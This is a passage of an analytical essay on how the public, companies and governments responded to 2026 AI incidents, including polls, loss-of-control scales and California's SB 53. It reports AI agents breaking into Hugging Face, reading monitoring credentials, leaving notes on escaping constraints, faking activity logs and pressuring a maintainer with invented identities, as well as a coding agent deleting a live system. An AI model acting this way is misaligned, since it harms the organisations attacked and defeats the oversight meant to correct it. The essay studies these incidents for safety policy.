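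Clarity is the difficult part. Few AI incidents are so well documented, and nobody seriously disputes the sequence of events, but people disagree about what it meant, and there is a credible innocent reading. OpenAI had told the models to hack and had removed the safeguards that normally discourage it, and the models were trying to get the answers to a test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report was struck that the agent only simulated the result whenever it used a destructive command on the company's cloud systems. Anthropic found no sign in its own cases that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and judged the cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

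Nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigators found that training may have encouraged the behaviour, because it had sometimes rewarded models for getting round a restriction. The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In four of Anthropic's test runs, an older model worked out that it was inside a real company's systems and carried on. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it realised this in a different test, though the company noted that three isolated incidents are not an experiment.

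Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of the company's constraints. Reuters could not establish whether this was connected to the Hugging Face break-in. The notes closely resemble those in the invented case of the copied model, which were supposed to be hard to explain innocently. Many people nonetheless offered innocent explanations when Platformer's columnist posted about the real ones.

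### What did people take it to mean?

The experts in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* mostly took the incident as a warning about hackers. They expected criminals and spies to have similar abilities within months, through models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. Chris Krebs, who used to run the American government's cybersecurity agency, advised companies to ask whether they could spot an AI in their networks and shut it down fast. This advice is sensible, but it would apply even if every AI did exactly as it was told.

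*The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security-intelligence company Recorded Future, puts more of the blame on OpenAI. The company's analysts found most of the individual techniques familiar. They were more worried that OpenAI had removed the models' behavioural safeguards without monitoring the models closely enough to compensate. They didn't think the machine had malicious aims, but they didn't dismiss the incident as a harmless laboratory accident either. They recommend narrower permissions, human approval for important actions, and automatic cut-offs.

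Platformer's columnist thought few people were ready to acknowledge what had happened. On the social network Bluesky, some people called the attack a marketing stunt, some argued that there was nothing to fear because software has no intentions, and others said the models were only repeating hacker stories from their training data. The columnist answered that losing control of a model which then attacks a business partner is poor marketing, and that a company with an intruder in its servers won't much care whether it is sentient.

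The answers are good, but a handful of hostile replies can't show how widely the objections were held, and the columnist discloses being engaged to somebody who works at Anthropic. The replies are more useful as examples of how people can remain unpersuaded by an event with an almost complete written record. The objectors accepted that the models had done it but denied that it meant anything.

These readings can all be partly right, since OpenAI may have supervised its models badly and the models may also have been misaligned. But the first reading makes the problem one for security teams to fix, the second for managers, and the third for legislators. People could therefore all agree that something had gone badly wrong in July and still not agree on a response.

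Several groups also saw the incident as a reason to do what they already wanted. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because it looked like hacking, so staff used a Chinese model that anyone can download. Within days Nvidia, which makes AI chips, had launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open models and tools for defence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Washington that same week to push for a fast rollout of the company's latest model, which was one of those involved in the break-in. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that people would respond to a small AI disaster with measures that spread or speed up AI. The response in July roughly matched that prediction, although Hugging Face's complaint about the refusals was fair.

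Other responses fit their prediction less well. In a podcast that month, Altman also said that developers might have to pace AI development so that society could adjust, according to HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'*. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI. The letter may be especially relevant to Chwe's example of four people on the corners of a square, because worried engineers at one company could now read the names of worried engineers at the others instead of guessing whether they existed.

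### Why did a resignation travel further than a break-in?

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were locked in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

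Coxon's post contained no new incident or data, and others had said much the same before. It passed 100 million views within days, whereas a similar resignation post from OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 drew 6.1 million and one from Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma in February 2026 drew about a million (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

One difference was that colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who had argued in 2020 that there might be no warning shots, now led the company's alignment science team. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*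 (2026). The same week, Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, joined OpenAI's board. He wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

The heads of three AI companies had signed the one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023 and kept working, whereas Coxon resigned. Giving up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world is a sacrifice that shows sincerity, as giving up experiments was for some who signed Paul Berg's letter. But Leike and Sharma had also resigned, so Coxon's sacrifice can't be the whole explanation.

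Lichtenberg attributes this mainly to timing. By September, large majorities of Americans opposed building data centres near them, and many people already had a grievance against the industry. The AI Futures Project's scenario about competing AIs makes a similar assumption about the hospital deaths it describes.

Lichtenberg's other, less flattering explanation is what Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he is right, or even good evidence that people agreed with him.

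Coxon's post gave the warning a kind of publicity that July's news had lacked. X shows how many times people have viewed a post, so anyone reading Coxon's could see that it had been viewed tens of millions of times. This made it common knowledge that many people had seen the warning, but readers could not tell what the others thought of it.

Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, was preparing legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Lichtenberg judges that no earlier warning, including the employees' letter in July, had produced such a quick response from both sides of politics.

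On 12 September Amodei published the essay with his forecast about swarms. He called on the whole industry to increase models' capabilities more slowly. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits with their governments' help, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, responded favourably.

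Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a race driven by money makes the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that every company observes benefits the leader, so Anthropic's proposal for one is weaker evidence of alarm than it would be from a company in third place. Anthropic had also removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

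However, the earlier calculation suggested that the leader would be the hardest to persuade, since it has the most to lose from a pause. And Amodei's third step, an agreement with governments such as China's, would be pointless as a way to hold off American rivals.

### What did governments do?

The American government acted on AI hacking before the Hugging Face break-in. In June the White House ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing the most capable models. The same month the Commerce Department temporarily restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, a step Recorded Future calls unprecedented. Officials acted because of what the models could do, rather than in response to an accident. This is a small counterexample to the idea that governments act only after a shock.

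States applied the first legal pressure after the break-ins. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and others asked the company to preserve its documents. Congress held discussions and produced proposals. By late November, states were still leading on regulation, federal politicians were arguing over whether to override them, and calls in Congress for new restrictions were growing.

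Donald Trump's statements about AI changed faster than the law did. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed any form of robust regulation, according to Bloomberg.

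The president's government signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei (2026) notes with approval in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord recommended steps across the industry similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. The accord is more solid evidence of change than the president's record, which could show either that he was coming to recognise the danger or that he says different things to different audiences.

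The United States and China also began talks, announcing a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details, while China said that AI should stay under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in December. The two governments can refer back to this agreement later, but neither has given anything up for it yet. Unlike the export restriction in June, the task force, the accord and the talks did not bind a named company.

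### Did anyone change what they were doing?

OpenAI held back some of its AI work for a while. By 23 July staff had shut down work on the family of experimental models behind most of the break-in, and two days later they stopped all training and use of the main one. The company also tightened its controls, which slowed research somewhat, and delayed its next model, Astra. AFP reported that by October people outside the company were using Astra to decipher old letters.

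Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training and changes to the company's security and organisation. Pausing is a good response to an accident, but any company would do the same with a broken machine, so the pauses show that people recognised a fault without showing that anyone recognised a larger danger.

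By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. It had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to protect the model from theft and work on its alignment. Its CEO, Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company would also wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it for research into making future models more capable.

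Amodei pointed out that six weeks is a lot when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. The calculation about two racing companies implied that neither would pause alone at any level of risk, but one company did pause briefly. That calculation left out benefits a real company might get from going slower, such as a better reputation with staff and customers. Amodei has long argued that these benefits can push rivals to copy good practice. The calculation also treated a pause as all or nothing, while a company may be able to pause for six weeks even if it could not pause for a year. The delay is therefore modest evidence that competition constrains companies less tightly than it does in the slow takeover stories.

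The events of July had more effect on engineers, who quickly changed what they did, while those of September got senators and a far larger public talking. Amodei's case is the most informative because he gave his reasons for concluding that development must slow down: AI had been speeding up AI research since roughly the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He did not give Coxon's resignation as a reason, though it may have affected when he published.

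That suggests the break-in did more to persuade the people best placed to understand it, while the resignation reached everyone else. The resignation might not have reached so many people without the break-in. Sharma's warning in February, before the break-ins, reached an audience about a hundredth the size of Coxon's. But opposition to data centres also grew in between, and Sharma had no serving head of alignment to confirm the story, so the comparison can't show how much the break-ins contributed.

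Even Anthropic, which slowed down most publicly, does not intend to stop. In his November essay, Amodei again wrote that halting AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

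## Is the public worried, and does it know that others are?

In the second half of September 2026, soon after Coxon's resignation, four national polls found most Americans uneasy about AI.

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September. It found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who called it "almost certain", according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

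The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

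For *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those who answered, 73% were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

Bad sampling is unlikely to explain the general result. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that chose their participants at random, and in all five, more Americans were negative about AI than positive. He left out polls of online panels that anyone can join because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center asked a randomly chosen panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

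The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. Even someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can honestly be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" cause it. A stricter question gets a much lower number than 73%. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

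### Worried about what?

Quinnipiac also found that 52% of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. This is compatible with the CBS result, because a person can fear both. But which danger people fear more affects what they will ask for. Someone who mainly fears criminals and hostile governments may want better AI for defence, which is what Nvidia's alliance offered after the break-in at Hugging Face.

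Americans agree more about the direction of policy than about how far to go. Given four options, 30% told Quinnipiac that companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47% said companies should slow down. *Politico*'s poll asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, and 48% chose to pause while 31% chose to continue. Some of those 48% would presumably have picked "slow down" if it had been offered. So about three-quarters of Americans want a slower pace, but most of them do not want a halt, and a company could claim to have met their demand by delaying one model by six weeks. More people, 86%, would make companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

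Grace worried that concern about AI could become a sign of belonging to one political side, and polls suggest this may be happening. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% and 56%, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a September poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. But the two parties' supporters still hold similar views on regulation. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

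### Did the events of 2026 change minds?

Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% said more harm and 38% said more good, and by March 2026 the split was 55% to 34%, according to trend figures from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In September it was 53% to 34%, almost unchanged, although AI agents had broken into several organisations and Coxon had resigned between the March and September polls. The question may be poorly suited to detecting a change, because an intruder in a software company's servers has little effect on most people's daily lives. Quinnipiac published no earlier results for its question about survival, so those answers can't be compared over time.

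Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series of surveys on whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in early August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since. The one large increase came in the months when people were getting used to ChatGPT and the heads of AI companies were signing a statement about extinction. Pew's latest survey was in June 2026, just before the Hugging Face break-in.

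Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, almost the same as the 64% in AP-NORC's September poll. But 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a speed. Among Pew's respondents with a view, 75% said AI was advancing too quickly, so the match may be a coincidence.

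Worry about extinction is not new either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters polled in July 2023 agreed with the exact wording of the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction. That was three years before the break-ins, which suggests that resistance required more than public worry.

Public opinion in other countries is harder to judge. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". If people in poorer countries are less afraid, their governments will have less reason to join a treaty. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of about 2,000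 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, but respondents ranked it as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

### The question nobody seems to have asked

All these polls measure first-order beliefs, meaning what each person thinks about AI. The ten officials' decision on a shutdown depended on what each thought the others would do. Quinnipiac's result would be the same even if everyone in its 73% believed they were in a worried minority.

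No published survey appears to have asked people how many others they think are worried about AI. One of the few that come close, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), found that 40% of Americans thought generative AI very or extremely risky for society, 32% thought so for the average American, and 23% for themselves. It measured how risky respondents thought AI was for other people, but not how worried they thought other people were.

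*Politico*'s poll did include one second-order question, which asked whether the heads of AI companies who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings. About half of respondents thought they do, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Someone in that 26% could know about every warning since 2023 without taking any of them as a sign that anyone else was afraid.

Pollsters could easily add the missing question. After asking people whether they are concerned about human survival, they could ask how many Americans out of 100 would say they were concerned, and compare the average guess with 73. Kestin and Soares could have asked a similar question on a smaller scale when they surveyed 89 people before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard in March 2026. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. The audience had chosen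 to attend, so the results are weak evidence about the public's views. But people at a public meeting can also see who else has come, and one more question could have measured whether the event changed how worried they thought the others were.

### How wrong people are about one another

Researchers have asked these questions about climate change. In a survey of 125 countries, 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to fight it, but people guessed that only 43% were (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026, *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*). In a survey of 6,119 Americans, 80–90% underestimated how many others were concerned about climate change or supported major climate policies (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022, *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*).

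The closest parallel to concern about extinction may be concern for people not yet born. Law, Young and Syropoulos, in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, asked roughly 500 Americans how many generations ahead they cared about, and asked another 500 to guess the average answer. They suggest that correcting the underestimate might increase support for curbing dangerous AI, among other policies, but they did not test this.

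| Attitude | Actual | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Would give 1% of income to climate action, 125 countries | 69% | 43% |
| Support for major climate policies, United States | 66–80% | 37–43% |
| Generations ahead that people care about at all, United States | 28 | 21 |
| Generations ahead that society's decisions should consider | 17 | 13 |
| Generations ahead that the government should consider | 16 | 13 |

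An error as large as the one about climate could decide whether a group acts. If each of the ten officials thought each colleague had a 43% chance of joining the shutdown, she would estimate about a one-in-three chance of finding the five she needed, and stay out. If she knew the real figure was 69%, she would estimate her chance at nearly nine in ten, and join. The errors about future generations are much smaller relative to the spread of the answers.

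Some of the gap may not be an error, because people like to sound generous and can tell a survey they would give 1% of their income without having to pay it. If many of the 69% would not pay, a guess of 43% could be close to the share who would.

Gallup's *Wealthy Nations Don't See Their Own Climate Anxiety* reports that in 2025, 51% of Americans called climate change a very serious threat, but only 10% believed that most others in the country felt the same. The 10% is the share of people who thought a majority felt this way, so the 41-point difference does not measure how far off anyone's estimate was. Across high-income countries, 49% saw a very serious threat and 20% thought most others did, but 49% is not a majority, so it was the 20% who were wrong.

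Gallup found hardly any gap outside high-income countries, whereas the survey about giving 1% of income found large gaps in places such as Guinea and Afghanistan. People may judge their neighbours' fears well but not their willingness to pay. A pollster studying AI would therefore need to ask people to estimate separately how many others are worried and how many would back a pause.

Americans may underestimate one another's worry about AI because they can see others using chatbots but can't see whether they are worried. In the Rutgers University survey, 48% of people who used AI daily said they were worried about it, though a colleague watching them type would be unlikely to guess. They resemble the students who sat calmly in the smoke. But the most alarmed people may also be the most vocal, so someone who read about AI mainly on X in the month of Coxon's post could easily overestimate how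 frightened everyone is. Without a survey asking people how worried they think others are, we can only guess whether they underestimate or overestimate that worry.

### Would telling people help?

Powdthavee and Geiger write that climate change studies show mixed results from correcting such errors, and that correction tends to work best when the error is large. Two experiments on other subjects suggest why results differ.

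In Saudi Arabia, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most young married men in their sample privately thought women should be free to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told half of the men the true figure. Of those men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others. In Hong Kong in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students how many other students planned to join a protest march the next day. Those who had underestimated the number became less likely to go.

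The Saudi men seem to have been held back by fear of what others would think, and the correction removed that fear. The Hong Kong students could leave the protesting to others, as an official can leave a shutdown to her colleagues. If so, learning that 73% of Americans are worried should make it easier for people to raise the subject at work or with a member of Congress, but it might not get them to protest.

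The AP-NORC story has already appeared in other outlets, including Fortune, which ran it as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But climate change is a discouraging precedent, because pollsters had been reporting majority support for climate action for years before Sparkman and colleagues found that most Americans still didn't know about it. Someone who reads a poll on their phone learns that others are worried, but not that those people have read it too. A senator who quoted the figure in a televised hearing would be closer to the loudspeaker in the butcher-and-baker experiment.

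Campaigners try to tell people that others are worried about AI too. The AI Policy Institute put that message in the title of *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which finds that voters chose mandatory safety standards whenever that was an option. Readers who know that the institute wants regulation may discount the report.

Accurate polls can also discourage people. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but did not list it, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. A reader who sees both numbers learns that many people share her fear but few are doing anything about it. *AI 2027* imagines that 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem after the memo about Agent-4 leaks. The voters answered before the July break-ins,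 so the 6% figure may have risen since.

### Does worry turn into action?

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote eighteen messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. On 20–21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered fifteen questions online. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling.

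Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, though they ranked fourth of the six among people aged 18–24. Telling people that others already agree worked less well than describing concrete harm. This is slight evidence against relying on polls to mobilise people, although a slogan about consensus is weaker than correcting someone's wrong guess about what others think.

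One limit of the method is that it ranks messages against one another, so existential risk could come last and still move many people. The test used only three messages per theme, and one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental-health score. Participants did not have to sign or send anything. The researchers also work for groups that want to mobilise the public. They ran the test nearly a year before Coxon's resignation, which was about extinction and reached far more people than any message about jobs has been shown to reach.

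Even jobs, the winning theme, may not prompt much action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Majorities in every age group also expected government policy to fall short, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, and about four in ten people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take his job, told Ortutay and Sanders that people relate to *The Terminator*, then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

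Data centres are the exception. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed building one for AI in their community, and 72% cited electricity costs and 64% water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026). Opponents have a specific building to oppose, a local council that can refuse permission, and a public meeting where they can see how many others object. They can also slow an AI company down without agreeing that its models are dangerous.

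## Can people agree in advance on what will count as an alarm?

Opponents of a data centre know when to object because the local council announces a hearing. There is no such announcement for a dangerous AI, but people who expect the warning signs to be ambiguous could choose one sign beforehand and agree on what each of them will do when it appears.

Stock exchanges already agree in advance on what counts as an alarm. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in American shares normally stops for fifteen minutes, as it did four times in March 2020. The exchanges can observe when the index crosses this threshold, and they must announce the halt. Every trader knows beforehand what will follow, so nobody has to judge whether the panic is justified or be the first to stop trading.

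Suppose the ten officials agree in January that they will all back a shutdown if an AI copies itself outside its developer's control. When one does so in June, each official only has to guess whether her colleagues will keep their word, not how they interpret the log. If she thinks each is 80% likely to do so, she has about a 98% chance of finding the five she needs. Even at 50%, joining is worthwhile, so the agreement can work among people who don't trust one another much. They may still argue over which events should count as alarms, but they will do it before anyone knows whose AI will set one off.

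### Scales for loss of control

To agree on a signal, people first need to agree on what "loss of control" means. A bill that two American senators introduced in September 2025 defines it to include an AI behaving contrary to its instructions, which could cover an ordinary bug. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The July break-ins meet the bill's definition but not the report's.

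Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, worry that such confusion will lead people to raise false alarms and miss early warnings. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes: severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They derived three bands from these. "Deviation" causes some harm but falls short of a national emergency. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

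The bands improve clarity, because an official can call July's break-ins a deviation without dismissing them or announcing a catastrophe. They add little warning time, because they sort events by the harm done. An AI that hid until it could win might go straight from no band to the worst one. Stix and colleagues also leave gradual disempowerment out of the scale because it is so uncertain.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, tries to get earlier warning by treating suspicious behaviour, as well as harm, as grounds for alarm. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in behaviour. The warning levels depend on where the signs appear and how many appear together.

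| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs anywhere |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more signs in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more signs in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fail, corrections don't work, and harm occurs on a large scale |

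In February the three declined to say which level the world had reached. On 6 August the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) put the summer's incidents at Level 2. Its main concern was a case at the UK AI Security Institute, where an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who spotted the attempt and refused.

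The think tank counted three signs in that case (unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation) and two in OpenAI's. Its table lists three signs in one case as a criterion for Level 4 and two as a criterion for Level 3, but it joins the criteria with "and/or", so readers can't tell whether meeting one is enough. Level 4 would have been a strange rating for an attack that one volunteer stopped, and Level 2 may well be more sensible. But a scale is meant to settle the rating in advance, and this one left it to the analysts' judgement. Level 2 also doesn't require anyone to act. The scale still adds some clarity, and its lower levels give some lead time, though Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the systems may already be in wide use by Level 4.

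### California's duty to report

California law supplies the duty that these scales lack. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

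- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

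Only the fourth kind of event can raise an alarm before anyone comes to harm. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The best-documented AI incident of the year therefore fell outside a law written with loss of control in mind. Yet the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which resembles the fourth kind of event, and OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking rather than deception of OpenAI.

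SB 53 improves reach more than publicity. Under the law, news of the copied model in the hypothetical case might have gone from six people to a state office within 15 days. But the reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents and removes the names, so the public might eventually see the copied model only as part of a total.

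Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article, that an earlier bill of his would have covered the break-in. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom ordered new safety rules in September 2026 that revived parts of the bill. The resulting proposals, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would widen incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If the proposals become law, California's rules would include an expected response to incidents as well as a duty to report them.

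*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) defends SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for later laws, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The defence is fair, but a reporting rule produces little evidence about near misses if its threshold excludes most of them.

### Watching from outside

A duty to report also fails if the developer doesn't understand what it has seen. OpenAI didn't for weeks, until it connected its agents to Hugging Face. *Signals in the Noise* examines how much outsiders could detect from information anyone can lawfully obtain. Its most promising methods are collecting conversations in which users report deceptive AI behaviour, looking for AI systems making unexpected connections across the internet, and comparing what an AI tells its operators with what it does. It also recommends watching traffic to the few cloud companies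 that run the most capable models, since an escaped agent would probably still need their computers.

Outside monitoring mainly improves reach, because journalists and researchers could raise an alarm that a company had missed or kept quiet. It might also give earlier warning of slow problems. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was asked to fix a routine bug. It deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The agent was working as designed, and nothing had escaped. *Signals in the Noise* concludes that open sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold the most revealing records. An outside monitor would therefore be better suited to raising awkward questions than to triggering an automatic shutdown.

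### Red lines and a line to Beijing

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. A red line is a use or behaviour that no government or company may allow. The campaign's examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. A treaty setting such lines would improve clarity, because crossing one would need no further interpretation. It would also improve publicity, because every government would know that the others had signed.

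The call left governments to choose the lines and decide how to enforce them. In early December 2026 they showed no sign of meeting its deadline. Even if they signed an agreement, a breach could be hard to detect. Anyone can photograph a tank that has crossed a border, but an AI that has copied itself may leave evidence only on a company's servers.

The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 improves reach, because each government can tell the other what it has seen, and it could add a few hours or days of lead time. It will improve clarity only if the two have agreed on which incidents to report. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in a 1971 agreement, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.

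A channel also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs, and China declined. An AI incident could easily happen during a similar quarrel.

Measured against the stock exchange's rule, each attempt lacks something.

| Attempt | Stated threshold | Who can observe it | Duty to report | Expected response |
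|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bands | Yes, based on harm | Anyone, once the harm is public | No | No |
| Levels 0 to 5 | Yes, but the criteria overlap | Analysts, if companies disclose enough | No | No |
| SB 53 | Yes, mostly after harm | The developer | Yes, to the state | Not yet |
| Open-source monitoring | No | Outsiders, in part | No | No |
| Red lines | Not yet agreed | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
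| US–China channel | Unclear | Each government | Unclear | Unclear |

### What players did without an agreed signal

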